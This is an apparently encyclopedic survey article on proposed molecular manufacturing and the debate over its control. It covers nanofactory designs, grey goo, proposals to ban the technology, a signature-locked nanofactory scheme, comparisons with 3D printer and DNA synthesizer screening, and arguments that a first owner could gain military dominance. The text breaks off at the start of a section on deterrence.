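# Control of molecular manufacturing and the fear of domination by whoever controls it

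## What molecular manufacturing is and who debated its control

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building solid products from cheap chemical feedstock. Computer-controlled machinery would guide reactive molecules into place and bond them where a design file specifies. The process is also called molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has built such a system. Nick Beckstead reviewed the field for the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) and found no scientific consensus on whether anyone could.

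The proposal still raised concerns about control because the machinery could make copies of itself. Whoever had the first working factory might soon have thousands and could use them to make weapons. From 1986 on, and mostly in the 2000s, a handful of writers asked who should control these machines, on what terms, and what would keep whoever controlled them from dominating everyone else.

### From single molecules to a tabletop factory

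In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. The lecture drew little attention from scientists at the time, according to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003), and Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science coined the word "nanotechnology" only fifteen years later. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word as a name for Feynman's idea in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986).

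Drexler's central device was the assembler. *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, a glossary from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, defines it as a general-purpose device that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in solution and react where they happen to meet. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against one chosen spot on a workpiece, then fetch the next. It could also build a copy of itself if given raw materials, energy and instructions, which Drexler imagined as a molecular version of punched tape.

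A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large enough to pick up. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Chris Phoenix (2003) calculated that a device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Following earlier designs by Drexler and others, he proposed fixing enormous numbers of these devices inside a box to work in parallel. An assembler fixed in this way is called a fabricator, and the whole box is called a nanofactory.

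In Phoenix's design, each fabricator turns feedstock into one "nanoblock", a cube about 200 nanometres across, roughly the size of the fabricator, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. In a process called convergent assembly, small robotic machinery presses eight nanoblocks together into a block twice as wide, larger machinery joins eight of those, and so on. After nineteen doublings, the block is about 10.5 centimetres wide and leaves the factory. The factory would be about a metre across and weigh about 9 kilograms without coolant, since most of it is empty space and coolant channels. It would make about 4 kilograms of product per cycle. Products could unfold after leaving, so they could be larger than the factory.

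In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004) argue that all this joining need not take long. Suppose the last stage takes 100 seconds to join eight half-metre pieces into a one-metre product. Machinery half the size has half as far to move, so it finishes a piece in 50 seconds. Four such machines deliver the eight pieces in the same 100 seconds, and the same reasoning applies at every stage below. About 30 doublings lead from a nanometre to a metre. Starting empty, the system would deliver its first product after about 200 seconds and another every 100 seconds after that.

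These are scaling rules, and they assume that the machinery at the molecular end can handle a block in a ten-millionth of a second. In Phoenix's design, the blocks spend only seconds in transit, and nearly all the wait is for the fabricators to finish their first blocks. He estimated that wait at three hours, extrapolating from an assembler that Merkle had sketched, and called the figure "plausible, though not defensible". Drexler's 1992 factory design, as Freitas and Merkle summarise it, would use different machinery to make a one-kilogram object in about an hour. The published estimates run from minutes to hours, and all depend on the speed of a device that does not exist. Phoenix assumed a working fabricator. *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Mike Treder's announcement of the paper, quotes Phoenix as saying that everything except the fabricator lay within present engineering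 practice. The dispute over feasibility, however, is mostly about the fabricator.

### Factories that make factories

In exponential manufacturing, nanofactories make more nanofactories, so production capacity can grow the way a bacterial colony does. In GiveWell's interview notes, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix gave the usual illustration that a factory that copies itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. The number of factories doubles daily, reaching 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, after 30 days. An ordinary factory that made one non-replicating machine a day would have produced 30 machines in that time.

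A day per copy is slower than Phoenix's design implies. A 9-kilogram factory that produces 4 kilograms every three hours makes its own weight in well under ten hours. But Phoenix budgeted about 140 kilowatt-hours of energy for each kilogram of product, or about 1,300 for each new factory. On the thirtieth day of daily doubling, the half-billion or so new factories would need roughly 700 terawatt-hours, about eight times the electricity the world generates in a day.

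Phoenix and Treder answered this in *Revolution in a Box*, an interview with Jamais Cascio (2006). They suggested that one of the first projects would be a huge solar array, and that panels from a nanofactory would generate the energy used to make them within a few days. On that assumption, growth would still be very fast by any industrial standard, but once existing power supplies ran short, the panels' output would limit it. The billion factories that a month of unobstructed doubling would produce is therefore a poor forecast. But the argument about military advantage requires far fewer factories, so it depends mainly on the early doublings, which use little energy.

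Besides copying, faster design would be a second source of speed. A nanofactory would build whatever a data file described, so engineers could prepare the files before any factory existed and run them on the day one did, a practice called design-ahead. Phoenix thought in 2003 that people could already do the preliminary design of a nanofactory and many of its products. Once factories existed, engineers could also test a design by building it in hours. Phoenix and Treder compared the change to the difference between two kinds of computer chip. A custom chip takes a team several months to design, largely because a single mistake could cost millions of dollars, while one person can design for a chip that accepts new designs after manufacture in one or two weeks. They acknowledged that safety-critical products would gain less.

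Design-ahead could also happen in secret. In the GiveWell notes, Phoenix describes a government programme like the Manhattan Project that would develop the component technologies in parallel while its designers stockpiled plans.

### The nanotechnology that governments funded

Most of what is now called nanotechnology has little to do with molecular manufacturing. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, defines its subject as understanding and controlling matter at dimensions between about 1 and 100 nanometres. That includes coatings, fine particles, carbon nanotubes and the features on computer chips. None of these is a programmable machine for building large objects out of molecules. The initiative had more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort toward molecular manufacturing, in that programme or elsewhere.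 Phoenix guessed in 2014 that spending on it was about $1 million a year, unless someone was running a secret project.

Why the funded field of nanotechnology separated from molecular manufacturing is disputed. Phoenix held that the field's leaders turned against molecular manufacturing partly because they worried that talk of its dangers would cost them money. The physicist Richard Jones of the University of Sheffield attributed the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science. Either or both could be right, but Congress did narrow the subject in one piece of legislation. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of safe development, covering self-replicating machines, the distribution of molecular manufacturing capability, encryption and defensive technologies. Freitas and Merkle record that the final law asked only for a one-time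 study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible. The National Research Council committee that carried out the study chose to consider molecularly precise manufacturing systems as well, and its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), left their feasibility open.

### Grey goo, and why weapons displaced it

The best-known danger of molecular manufacturing is grey goo. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines, tougher than bacteria and able to live on almost anything, might spread on the wind and destroy the biosphere in days. He and Phoenix later argued in the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing does not need such machines. A fabricator fixed in a factory can't move about or feed itself, and it stops working when unplugged.

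Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, reproduces a CRN passage listing five abilities that an engineer would have to fit into one very small device to make goo. The device would have to travel, survive exposure behind a protective shell, carry a complete set of its own blueprints and a computer to read them, break down random chemicals into feedstock, and build. Making it would take a great deal of work, and it would have no commercial value and almost no military value. Weapons that don't copy themselves would be easier to build and far more likely to attract investment, so Phoenix and Drexler thought the subject belonged with military competition and arms control.

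The argument is good against accidents but weaker against malice, and neither man claimed otherwise. They wrote in their paper that the law should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine, and Phoenix still thought in 2014 that somebody would probably try to make goo eventually. But goo was no longer the main concern. Treder wrote in 2003 that "the factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." The next year, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" and wished he had described desktop factories sooner, so that readers would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He wrote that the chief danger lay in what people would choose to do with the technology in a world of economic and strategic competition.

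### The people and the organisations

The debate began in 1986 with Drexler's book and the founding of the Foresight Institute. Foresight held conferences and published popular material. With a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, it also ran the workshop that led to voluntary safety guidelines for developers, which appeared in 1999 and 2000. Drexler later left Foresight.

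Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland gave the first extended treatment of how the technology might affect relations between states in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper he presented at Foresight's conference in November 1997. Gubrud (1997) argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that factories able to multiply an arsenal quickly would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable. He also wrote that there was no race to build assemblers and that "no one is even close".

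The subject reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired*. Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that societies should give up certain technologies altogether, including molecular manufacturing. In Foresight's circle, Merkle prepared a reply for a symposium at Stanford that same month, and Freitas later argued more fully that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the people working on defences. By late 2003 Joy himself was saying that the technologies would not stop themselves and that the "good guys" needed a head start.

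Phoenix and Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002. Phoenix did the technical research, and Treder had managed technology and communications companies. Their founding announcement (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003) described a world of wide beneficial use in which "effective administration of the technology" would limit malicious uses. The idea of administering the technology set CRN apart from both Joy and the enthusiasts. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) gave that idea a concrete form, a self-contained nanofactory under central control.

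These organizations were tiny. In 2006 CRN had no paid staff. Its founders worked on it instead of pursuing paid careers, though they had recruited a volunteer task force of more than 60 people. Open Philanthropy found that Foresight took in $814,135 in 2013 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing $2,194, but could not find figures for CRN.

Many of them had also worked together. Freitas and Merkle helped draft Foresight's guidelines, and Zyvex, the first company to endorse those guidelines, employed them both. Phoenix based his nanofactory loosely on Merkle's assembler and wrote the grey goo paper with Drexler. Beckstead's review is the closest to an outside assessment of the risks, but he disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Phoenix and two sceptical physicists, Jones and Philip Moriarty. When several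 of these authors agree about a danger, they are often repeating a line of reasoning shared among colleagues, so their agreement should count as one argument rather than several.

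## The restricted nanofactory as an alternative to a ban or free access

Early writers on control saw a range of options, from giving up molecular manufacturing to letting anyone build and use a nanofactory. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, added two options in between, confining the work to the military and regulating civilian research lightly. In this view, every step toward safety also withholds some of the benefits.

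CRN's founders, Phoenix and Treder, proposed distributing nanofactories almost without limit while controlling what the factories could build. They designed the scheme to avoid the faults they saw in both free access and a ban, the option with the better-known advocates.

### The case for giving the technology up

Joy's essay in Wired (2000) contrasted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments had developed largely in their own laboratories, with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which companies were developing for profit. Joy feared that knowledge alone might be enough to turn these newer technologies into weapons. Because their products might copy themselves, a small group could do the kind of damage that had once required a state.

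Joy did not think defences would help. Drexler had suggested an "active shield", a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a shield from attacking the biosphere, as in an autoimmune disease. He concluded that the only option left was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

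Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. He argued that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so the United States was safer if nobody created them. The same reasoning applies very well to a factory that can copy itself.

Joy admitted that verification would be difficult. Inspection is harder the more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work, and nanotechnology doesn't divide neatly into military and commercial uses. He expected inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to swear something like a Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so harmed them badly.

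In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Howard (2002), who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, tried to turn the idea into a treaty. He sketched two versions of an "inner space" treaty for the world of atoms and molecules, modelled on the 1967 treaty that bans weapons of mass destruction from outer space. Version A would allow only peaceful engineering at that scale. Version B would forbid all engineering at that scale and treat the atomic realm as a wilderness. Howard thought negotiators would have to choose between them, because Version A assumes that the danger lies in what other people might do with the technology, while Version B assumes that it lies in the technology itself.

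Howard himself noted that the logic of Version B would also abolish nuclear energy and nuclear research. The Foresight Institute's short notice *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* objected that this version, if anyone could enforce it, would essentially halt all scientific and technological advance.

Howard expected something like Version A to win because so much money was flowing into the field. He left open who would draw the line between defensive and offensive work, and how inspectors could examine commercial laboratories without exposing trade secrets. He also pointed out that negotiators can't write good rules until they know what the technology can do, and by then the rules may come too late. In the short run, he asked only that diplomats start talking. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had carried an agenda item on new weapons of mass destruction since 1978 but had never used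 it.

### Why critics expected a ban to fail

Drexler once tried a private form of relinquishment. According to Reynolds, he at first kept quiet about his idea because he feared where it might lead. He changed his mind when he realized that other people could have the same idea, and he later discovered that Feynman already had.

Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, listed several problems with a legal ban. The first was definition. A law against assemblers alone would leave people free to do nearly all the research leading up to one, and they would finish the work in secret. A broader law would cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. The second was concealment. Researchers used computers and scanning microscopes, some of them homemade, and had no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant for inspectors to find. The third was bureaucracy. Officials would have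 to approve any research close to the forbidden area, which would slow honest scientists without stopping dishonest ones.

Reynolds thought the fourth problem, perfection, was the most serious. A ban that stopped 99.999 per cent of research but missed a few projects sponsored by rogue states would give those states a monopoly, and everyone who had obeyed the law would have no countermeasures.

Freitas relied on the same point when he objected that a ban would mainly hold back the people working on defences. He quoted Reynolds, who recalls that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example is weaker than it looks, because the German missiles came from a state military programme and the British law bound only private experimenters in one country. It is some evidence against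 one country disarming alone, but Joy and Howard wanted an international agreement.

The history of biological weapons is a better test because it includes an international agreement. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, points out that the Soviet Union and several other signatories of the 1972 convention secretly expanded their programmes after signing it. The convention had no means of investigation or enforcement. Joy's best precedent is therefore a case in which one superpower relinquished its weapons and the other cheated. Hughes took the dangers as seriously as Joy did and wanted international agencies with the power to inspect and punish, but he conceded that the United Nations had rarely managed to compel a determined state.

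The inventor Ray Kurzweil also answered Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) considered the technologies inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Reynolds was almost as critical of leaving the work to the military. He could see the attraction, since steamships, repeating rifles and high explosives had given Western powers nearly unchallenged supremacy in the nineteenth century. But he doubted that secrecy rules would work, and gave an example involving the US Atomic Energy Act, which made some information secret from the moment anyone discovered it. In 1953 a scientist who had left the weapons programme asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe because he was sure that calculations he had done in his own laboratory would count as secret. It had been illegal for him to produce them without a security clearance, and the government did not think it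 could give him one. Reynolds expected worse problems with nanotechnology, because more people already had the relevant knowledge and experiments were easier to start.

These arguments are convincing against a ban that somebody can evade, which probably means any ban. But they also create a difficulty for the people who made them, because a laboratory small enough to evade a ban can also hide from a regulator. Anyone who proposes an alternative to a ban therefore has to explain why fewer people would want to hide under it.

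### Separating the factory from its products

Phoenix and Treder argued that without legal nanofactories, demand for cheap goods would build up and "virtually guarantee" a black market. They also thought a second development project would be far easier than the first, and far more dangerous. They thought the best way to discourage one was to make the first nanofactory available to nearly everybody, so that few people would have a reason to build their own.

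The explanation covers people who want cheap goods, but not a government or a terrorist group that wants items the legal factory won't make and so has no substitute in a restricted factory.

To make wide distribution safe, the two men distinguished between a molecular manufacturing system's ability to make more manufacturing capacity and its ability to make products. Most products would be unable to manufacture anything. They wrote that a car made by a nanofactory could no more turn into grey goo than a steel car could. Society could therefore judge each product on its own merits, much as it already judges drugs and power tools, and reserve the strictest control for the factory.

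The factory's construction helps, because every instruction reaches the fabricators through one interface. A lock on that interface controls the whole machine.

The simplest restriction would be to store a limited number of safe designs in the factory and provide no way to add others. Phoenix and Treder considered this fairly reliable but not very useful, and they worried that somebody could take the factory apart and change the stored designs.

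They preferred to connect each factory to a central controller. Before building anything, the factory would request permission, and it would also report on its own condition. In the strictest version it would need a continuous connection and would permanently disable itself if it lost one. The connection has several uses:

- The factory could report an attempt to open it while the attempt was happening, and the police could arrest the person responsible.
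- If engineers found a security flaw in one model, the administrator could shut down every factory of that model remotely.
- The administrator would know where each factory was and could apply local law to what it made.

The lock would be a cryptographic signature. In a standard signature scheme, the administrator keeps a secret number called a private key, and every factory contains a matching public key. To approve a design, the administrator's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint and uses the private key to turn that fingerprint into a signature. The factory recalculates the fingerprint from the file it receives and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has altered even one character of the file, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. A design from outside the library has no valid signature. The factory builds only what the administrator has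 signed, so it doesn't need to detect whether a design is a weapon.

An approved file could also carry conditions, such as a doctor's request for a medical instrument or a payment from the buyer to the designer.

Rapid invention was one of the main benefits Phoenix and Treder hoped to keep, and it would have been lost if officials had to study every design. The last part of their scheme therefore had most designers work with a kit of ready-made blocks. Each block would be 1,000 atoms on a side, about the size of the nanoblocks in Phoenix's factory design, and would contain a billion atoms. A block could hold a tiny motor or a computer, but blocks are too coarse to handle individual molecules, which a fabricator must do. As long as no block in the kit contained machinery for bonding molecules, nobody could assemble the blocks into a new kind of nanofactory.

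Since the factory would itself be an approved product, it could copy itself freely, and each copy would carry the same lock.

### A water pump and a fabricator

Suppose an engineer designs a village water pump on her computer from standard blocks. While she is working on it, only she can have it built, and she can make a prototype, test it and try again the same day. When she submits the finished design, software checks the size of the blocks, the energy and power the pump contains, its mechanical soundness and its computing power. A simple product might need no other review, but a more powerful one would go through a safety assessment like those used today. She sets her licence terms, governments mark where people may make the pump, and the signed file enters a worldwide catalogue. A customer's factory then requests the file, checks the signature and builds the pump.

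Someone might want a fabricator outside any factory, but the design kit contains no block that can do the chemistry. If he designs one atom by atom in other software, the file has no signature and the factory won't build it. Submitting it for approval would tell the authorities what he is doing. If the lock works, the scheme handles this case well.

An armed drone is harder to prevent. Ordinary blocks can supply the motors, computer and light, strong body it needs, so the limit on block size doesn't stop anyone from building one. Prevention depends entirely on the approval process, which Phoenix and Treder acknowledged relies partly on human institutions. They wanted software to handle most designs so that people could concentrate on the few risky ones.

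Their paper doesn't fully address prototypes. If an inventor can build a design before anyone has approved it, a person who needs only one weapon may never have to apply for approval. Only the limits in the design software would stop them. Phoenix and Treder would have required an engineering certificate for more powerful designs, but they also said that any responsible adult could get one. They offered reassurance that even a malicious engineer could not get around the factory's programming to make an illicit fabricator. That may be true, but the engineer might want to make a weapon instead. The administrator could tighten the rules for prototypes, but this would limit some of the quick experimentation that the blocks were supposed to protect.

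### Sealed laboratories, voluntary guidelines and a narrower ban

CRN's scheme had predecessors. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described "limited assemblers" that would make only approved products. *Unbounding the Future* (1991, available online from the Foresight Institute), which he co-wrote, returned to the idea and said that neither the limited assemblers nor their products would be able to copy themselves. CRN dropped this restriction, so its factories could multiply as fast as people wanted them. This would spread the benefits quickly and also make the lock much more important.

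Drexler proposed sealed assembler labs for researchers. A device a thousandth of a millimetre across needs little room, and a wall one centimetre thick around it would be like a wall several kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate the device. Researchers could build anything inside, including something designed to be dangerous, because only information could get out. A researcher in Texas could run experiments in a laboratory in Maine. The laboratory would keep its customers' work confidential and would be accountable to regulators for keeping the seal intact.

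A sealed lab gives researchers more freedom than CRN's blocks, since they can work with single atoms. But information is allowed to leave the lab, and that information could include a tested design for a weapon. The design would do no harm as long as no factory outside could build the weapon, so the sealed lab still needs something like CRN's lock.

*Unbounding the Future* advises readers to assume that someone will eventually escape regulation and build new weapons. It calls for rules loose enough that honest people have no reason to break them, and describes the purpose of the rules as buying time to develop defences.

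The voluntary Foresight Guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, already separate access to products from access to the technology that makes them. Under them, products should be available without restriction unless they threaten global security, while the ability to develop molecular manufacturing should go, where possible, only to people who have agreed to the rules. CRN's two-part division was therefore not entirely new, but CRN also proposed a machine that would enforce it.

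Most of the Guidelines' technical advice concerns replicators, which should be unable to copy themselves in a natural environment. A replicator might need a "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, or depend on instructions broadcast from outside. Designers should encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error turns all of it into nonsense, and replication systems should leave an audit trail. Developers who complied might get cheaper insurance, and those who refused should, if possible, be at a disadvantage in the market. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the document "a bit too cautious".

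Reynolds liked the Guidelines because they followed the example of biotechnology. In the early 1970s, biologists who were worried about moving genes between species agreed to suspend certain experiments. They drew up safety rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health made them a condition of its funding. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily. The feared epidemics never came, the industry grew, and Reynolds called the result the most successful control of a technology in the last century.

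The biologists' rules are a real success, but mostly in preventing accidents. The biologists all wanted to avoid starting an epidemic, and they could do so by following the rules. Reynolds wrote in the same article that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse. He expected built-in safeguards to work well against accidents and to help against people who meant harm, though such people could still get around them.

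Freitas wanted the law to forbid a narrow class of machines and regulate the rest. In 2000 he called for an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological replicators that could forage for themselves, but he would have allowed computer simulations to continue. He compared this mix of bans and regulation to how governments treat things that burn or explode. Anyone can buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals can use larger fireworks, the military keeps plastic explosives, and treaties limit nuclear weapons to a handful of states.

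The narrow ban fits Freitas's argument against a general one, because it leaves nearly all useful work legal and gives honest researchers little reason to hide. He accepted that criminals would break it, as they break drug laws, and relied on monitoring and on defences prepared in advance. But a ban on foraging replicators deals mainly with grey goo. For weapons made in legal factories, he offered only the general principle that riskier products should face stricter rules. CRN's lock was an attempt to enforce that principle inside the machine.

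### How strong the lock would have to be

Phoenix and Treder concluded that the control structure could apparently be made "virtually unbreakable". They based this on the cryptography in smart cards and digital phones, and on the copy protection that media companies were about to introduce. In the same paper, they explained that the controls would have to be this strong because anyone who got one factory to build an unapproved product could have it build an unrestricted factory, and then distribute copies.

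A simple calculation shows roughly how secure each factory would have to be. Suppose a billion factories are in use, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of failing to keep its owner out. The chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent would require a chance of about one in a hundred billion for each factory. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since people would share methods and the best-equipped groups would try hardest. The administrator would also learn from failed attempts. But nobody has shown that any consumer machine can be this secure against owners who can keep it for years.

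If the restrictions fail even once, the scheme has few ways to recover. If the number of unrestricted factories doubled every day, one would become about a thousand in ten days. The administrator could shut down the flawed model, but not the unrestricted factories, because whoever built them would leave out the remote switch.

Even if the mathematics of the signature were secure, the rest of the machine would have to be secure too. Film companies encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could read them. In 1999, after one company's software player had left its key poorly protected, programmers released a program that could decrypt the discs on an ordinary computer, and the industry never restored that protection. A sealed nanofactory that alerts the police would be much harder to break into than a DVD, but a breach could do more harm than the lost sales the studios suffered.

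The alarm works only if the local police respond, and they won't if the person opening the factory works for the government. A factory that destroys itself when it loses its connection would also be a poor tool for emergency aid, which Phoenix and Treder listed among the benefits, because disasters bring down networks. A grace period would help aid workers, but it would also give anyone else time to tamper with the machine. A separate danger is that the lock offers no protection against whoever holds the signing key.

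### Printers and DNA synthesizers that refuse designs

3D printers already build objects from data files, and governments have started asking for printers that block certain files. In March 2025 Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, asked the printer company Creality to install software that would detect gun parts and block their printing. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring blocking technology on 3D printers, and legislators in Washington State and California introduced bills with the same aim.

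These proposals use the opposite kind of lock from CRN's. A 3D printer would accept any file unless software recognized it as a gun part, and a gun part can look like harmless hardware. CRN's factory would reject any file without a signature, so it would not need to identify dangerous designs itself. But somebody has to decide which files to sign, and if software makes most of those decisions, as Phoenix and Treder hoped, it would have to identify dangerous designs at the approval stage. The printer proposals also came when people already owned large numbers of printers without locks. CRN wanted the lock in place from the first nanofactory onward, which would avoid that problem if the first developer cooperated.

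Benchtop DNA synthesizers are a closer comparison, since they assemble molecules to order and some of those molecules could help someone make a pathogen. In voluntary guidance issued in 2023, the US health department recommended that manufacturers build in the ability to verify users, screen sequences and keep a log. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that followed screening rules. In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework, but the deadline passed without a new one. The technical safeguards had been proposed well before there was a stable rule requiring them.

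*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested the screening software that DNA suppliers use on versions of dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The software missed many of them, but after its developers issued updates, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work. This supports CRN's view that a machine that refuses designs should stay connected so that someone can correct its mistakes. A 97 per cent detection rate is useful for DNA orders, where screening is one of several safeguards, but the same rate would be riskier for a nanofactory because the designs it missed could include one for another nanofactory.

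Neither comparison tests a signature lock on a machine that can copy itself, and no such machine exists. Even a perfect lock would restrict only the factories that had one. A government that developed its own fabricator would not be bound by the administrator's restrictions, and Phoenix and Treder themselves thought its project would be much easier than the first. They hoped that cheap, legal factories would leave few people wanting to develop their own. The administrator would need other powers to stop those who still tried.

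## How control of production could become military and economic dominance

For a while, a government with its own fabricator might be the only one with unrestricted nanofactories. Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that the first state with assemblers could quickly build a "decisive military force". Treder went further in a 2006 essay, *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, writing that if only one side in a war had nano-built weapons, the war might end very quickly and leave the winner "in total command of the world". Phoenix was more cautious, writing that a country with lots of cutting-edge weapons "potentially could take over the world", as quoted in Newswise's *Massive Manufacturing*.

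All three warnings rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Nanofactories can make nanofactories, so their owner's production capacity doubles quickly.
2. Engineers have prepared designs in advance, so the owner can start making useful things at once.
3. The owner can turn this capacity into effective weapons and valuable goods.
4. Rivals can't match the owner, or deter it, in time.
5. The first owner can therefore dominate everyone else.

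The conclusion requires all four premises to be true of the same owner at the same time. Fast doubling is of little use to a country whose weapons don't work, and working weapons may not help much if a rival can still destroy the country's cities.

### What a ten-day lead is worth

Estimates of the doubling time range from minutes to hours. Phoenix wrote in *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* (2003) that capacity could double "in a matter of hours". Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing* suggests that a system could produce its own mass in about an hour, partly on the grounds that bacteria can. Gubrud's 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, allows for copying times as short as fifteen minutes.

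With a slower doubling time of one day, a country that starts ten days before a rival with identical factories will have doubled ten times, to 2^10 or 1,024 factories, when the rival switches on its first. It stays 1,024 times ahead as long as both keep doubling. In general, the advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time, so it is hard to judge how much a lead matters without knowing the doubling time.

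| Doubling time | Advantage from a ten-day lead | Lead needed for a 1,024-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Leader runs out of resources before the follower starts | 2.5 hours |
| 1 day | 1,024-fold | 10 days |
| 30 days | 1.26-fold | 300 days |
| 1 year | 1.02-fold | 10 years |

Eventually the leader runs short of feedstock, energy or land, and its capacity levels off while the follower's keeps growing. If both countries face the same limit, the follower catches up within ten days of the leader reaching it, so the leader's thousandfold advantage is temporary.

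The energy budget in Phoenix's nanofactory design gives a rough idea of when that would happen. Each new factory takes about 1,300 kilowatt-hours to build, so daily doubling from a single factory would need about 11 terawatt-hours on the twenty-fourth day, close to everything the United States generates in a day. A follower with a grid of the same size would catch up around day 34. If the leader gave its entire electricity supply to nanofactories, they would make about 80,000 tonnes of product a day, at 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. American steel mills make more than twice that weight of steel each day. The products might be far better than steel, but their tonnage alone would not give the leader an overwhelming industrial lead.

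The leader could raise its energy limit by building solar panels, as Phoenix and Treder proposed. If the panels take three days to generate the energy used to build them, the leader's energy supply can double only about every three days, even if it spends all its energy on more panels. If the follower grows at the same pace, a ten-day lead gives the leader an advantage of about ten to one instead of a thousand to one.

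The lead in finished weapons would last longer than the lead in factories. If both countries put all their capacity into growth until they reach the limit, and then switch to weapons, the leader will have ten days' full production of weapons when the follower starts making them. Ten days later the leader will have twice as many weapons as the follower, and after ninety days about 1.1 times as many. But Nanotechnology Now expects such weapons to become obsolete almost immediately, in which case the leader's older stockpile would be worth less than its size suggests.

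These calculations assume equal limits, but the leader might use its head start to make them unequal, by claiming more land and sea for its panels or by attacking the follower's factories. The calculations also begin only once a factory is working. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix identify a major variable in assessing the risks as the time it would take to reach exponential spread.

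### Designs that nobody has fought with

Phoenix thought a complete nanofactory and its products could follow the first assembler in well under a year, because much of the design work would already be done.

*Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), a paper on how a company might exploit molecular manufacturing, predicts that nanofactories would speed up the building of new capital more than the development of new products. A company could therefore have enormous production capacity but fairly few products worth making. For example, it could make enough fuel for the whole world well before it had designs that could compete in a wide range of industries.

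Design-ahead is probably less reliable for weapons than for fuel plants, because testing a weapon's motor can't show how an enemy will respond to the weapon. Gubrud complained that people who imagine future wars tend to assume that their own superweapons will work flawlessly, and that the enemy will behave as expected and fail to match the technology. Rivals can also stockpile designs and would then need only a fabricator to begin, so design-ahead shortens the follower's delay as well as the leader's.

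Phoenix expected molecular manufacturing to give its owner an overwhelming advantage in conventional war through improvements in logistics, miniaturization and cost. In GiveWell's 2014 interview notes, he still thinks attacking with nanofactories would be much easier than defending against weapons made in them, given the possible scale, quantity and variety of those weapons. But he lists the balance between attack and defence as uncertain, and suggests that a funder convene experts to check his analysis and other people's.

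A milder form of the worry applies to ordinary nanotechnology. Article 36 (2017), a British organization that works on weapons policy, reported concerns that some nano-enhanced technologies could favour the attacker, which might weaken belief in deterrence and lead to an arms race. This shows that people who had no interest in nanofactories took the general concern seriously, though not that nanofactories would favour attackers.

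Weapons also need people to run them. Gubrud pointed out that the number of people available, more than materials or technology, limited production and the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. People also get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting in senseless wars. A country with a thousand times as many weapons but the same number of soldiers would not have an army a thousand times as strong. Gubrud expected artificial intelligence to remove this limit eventually, and he thought such AI could start much the same arms race even if assemblers proved unworkable. The third premise therefore depends partly on AI, or at least on weapons that need very little supervision.

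### Why Treder expected deterrence to fail

Treder (2005) argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that mutually assured destruction and trade had prevented a third world war. Each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, and trade gave countries a reason to stay on good terms. He expected molecular manufacturing to weaken both.

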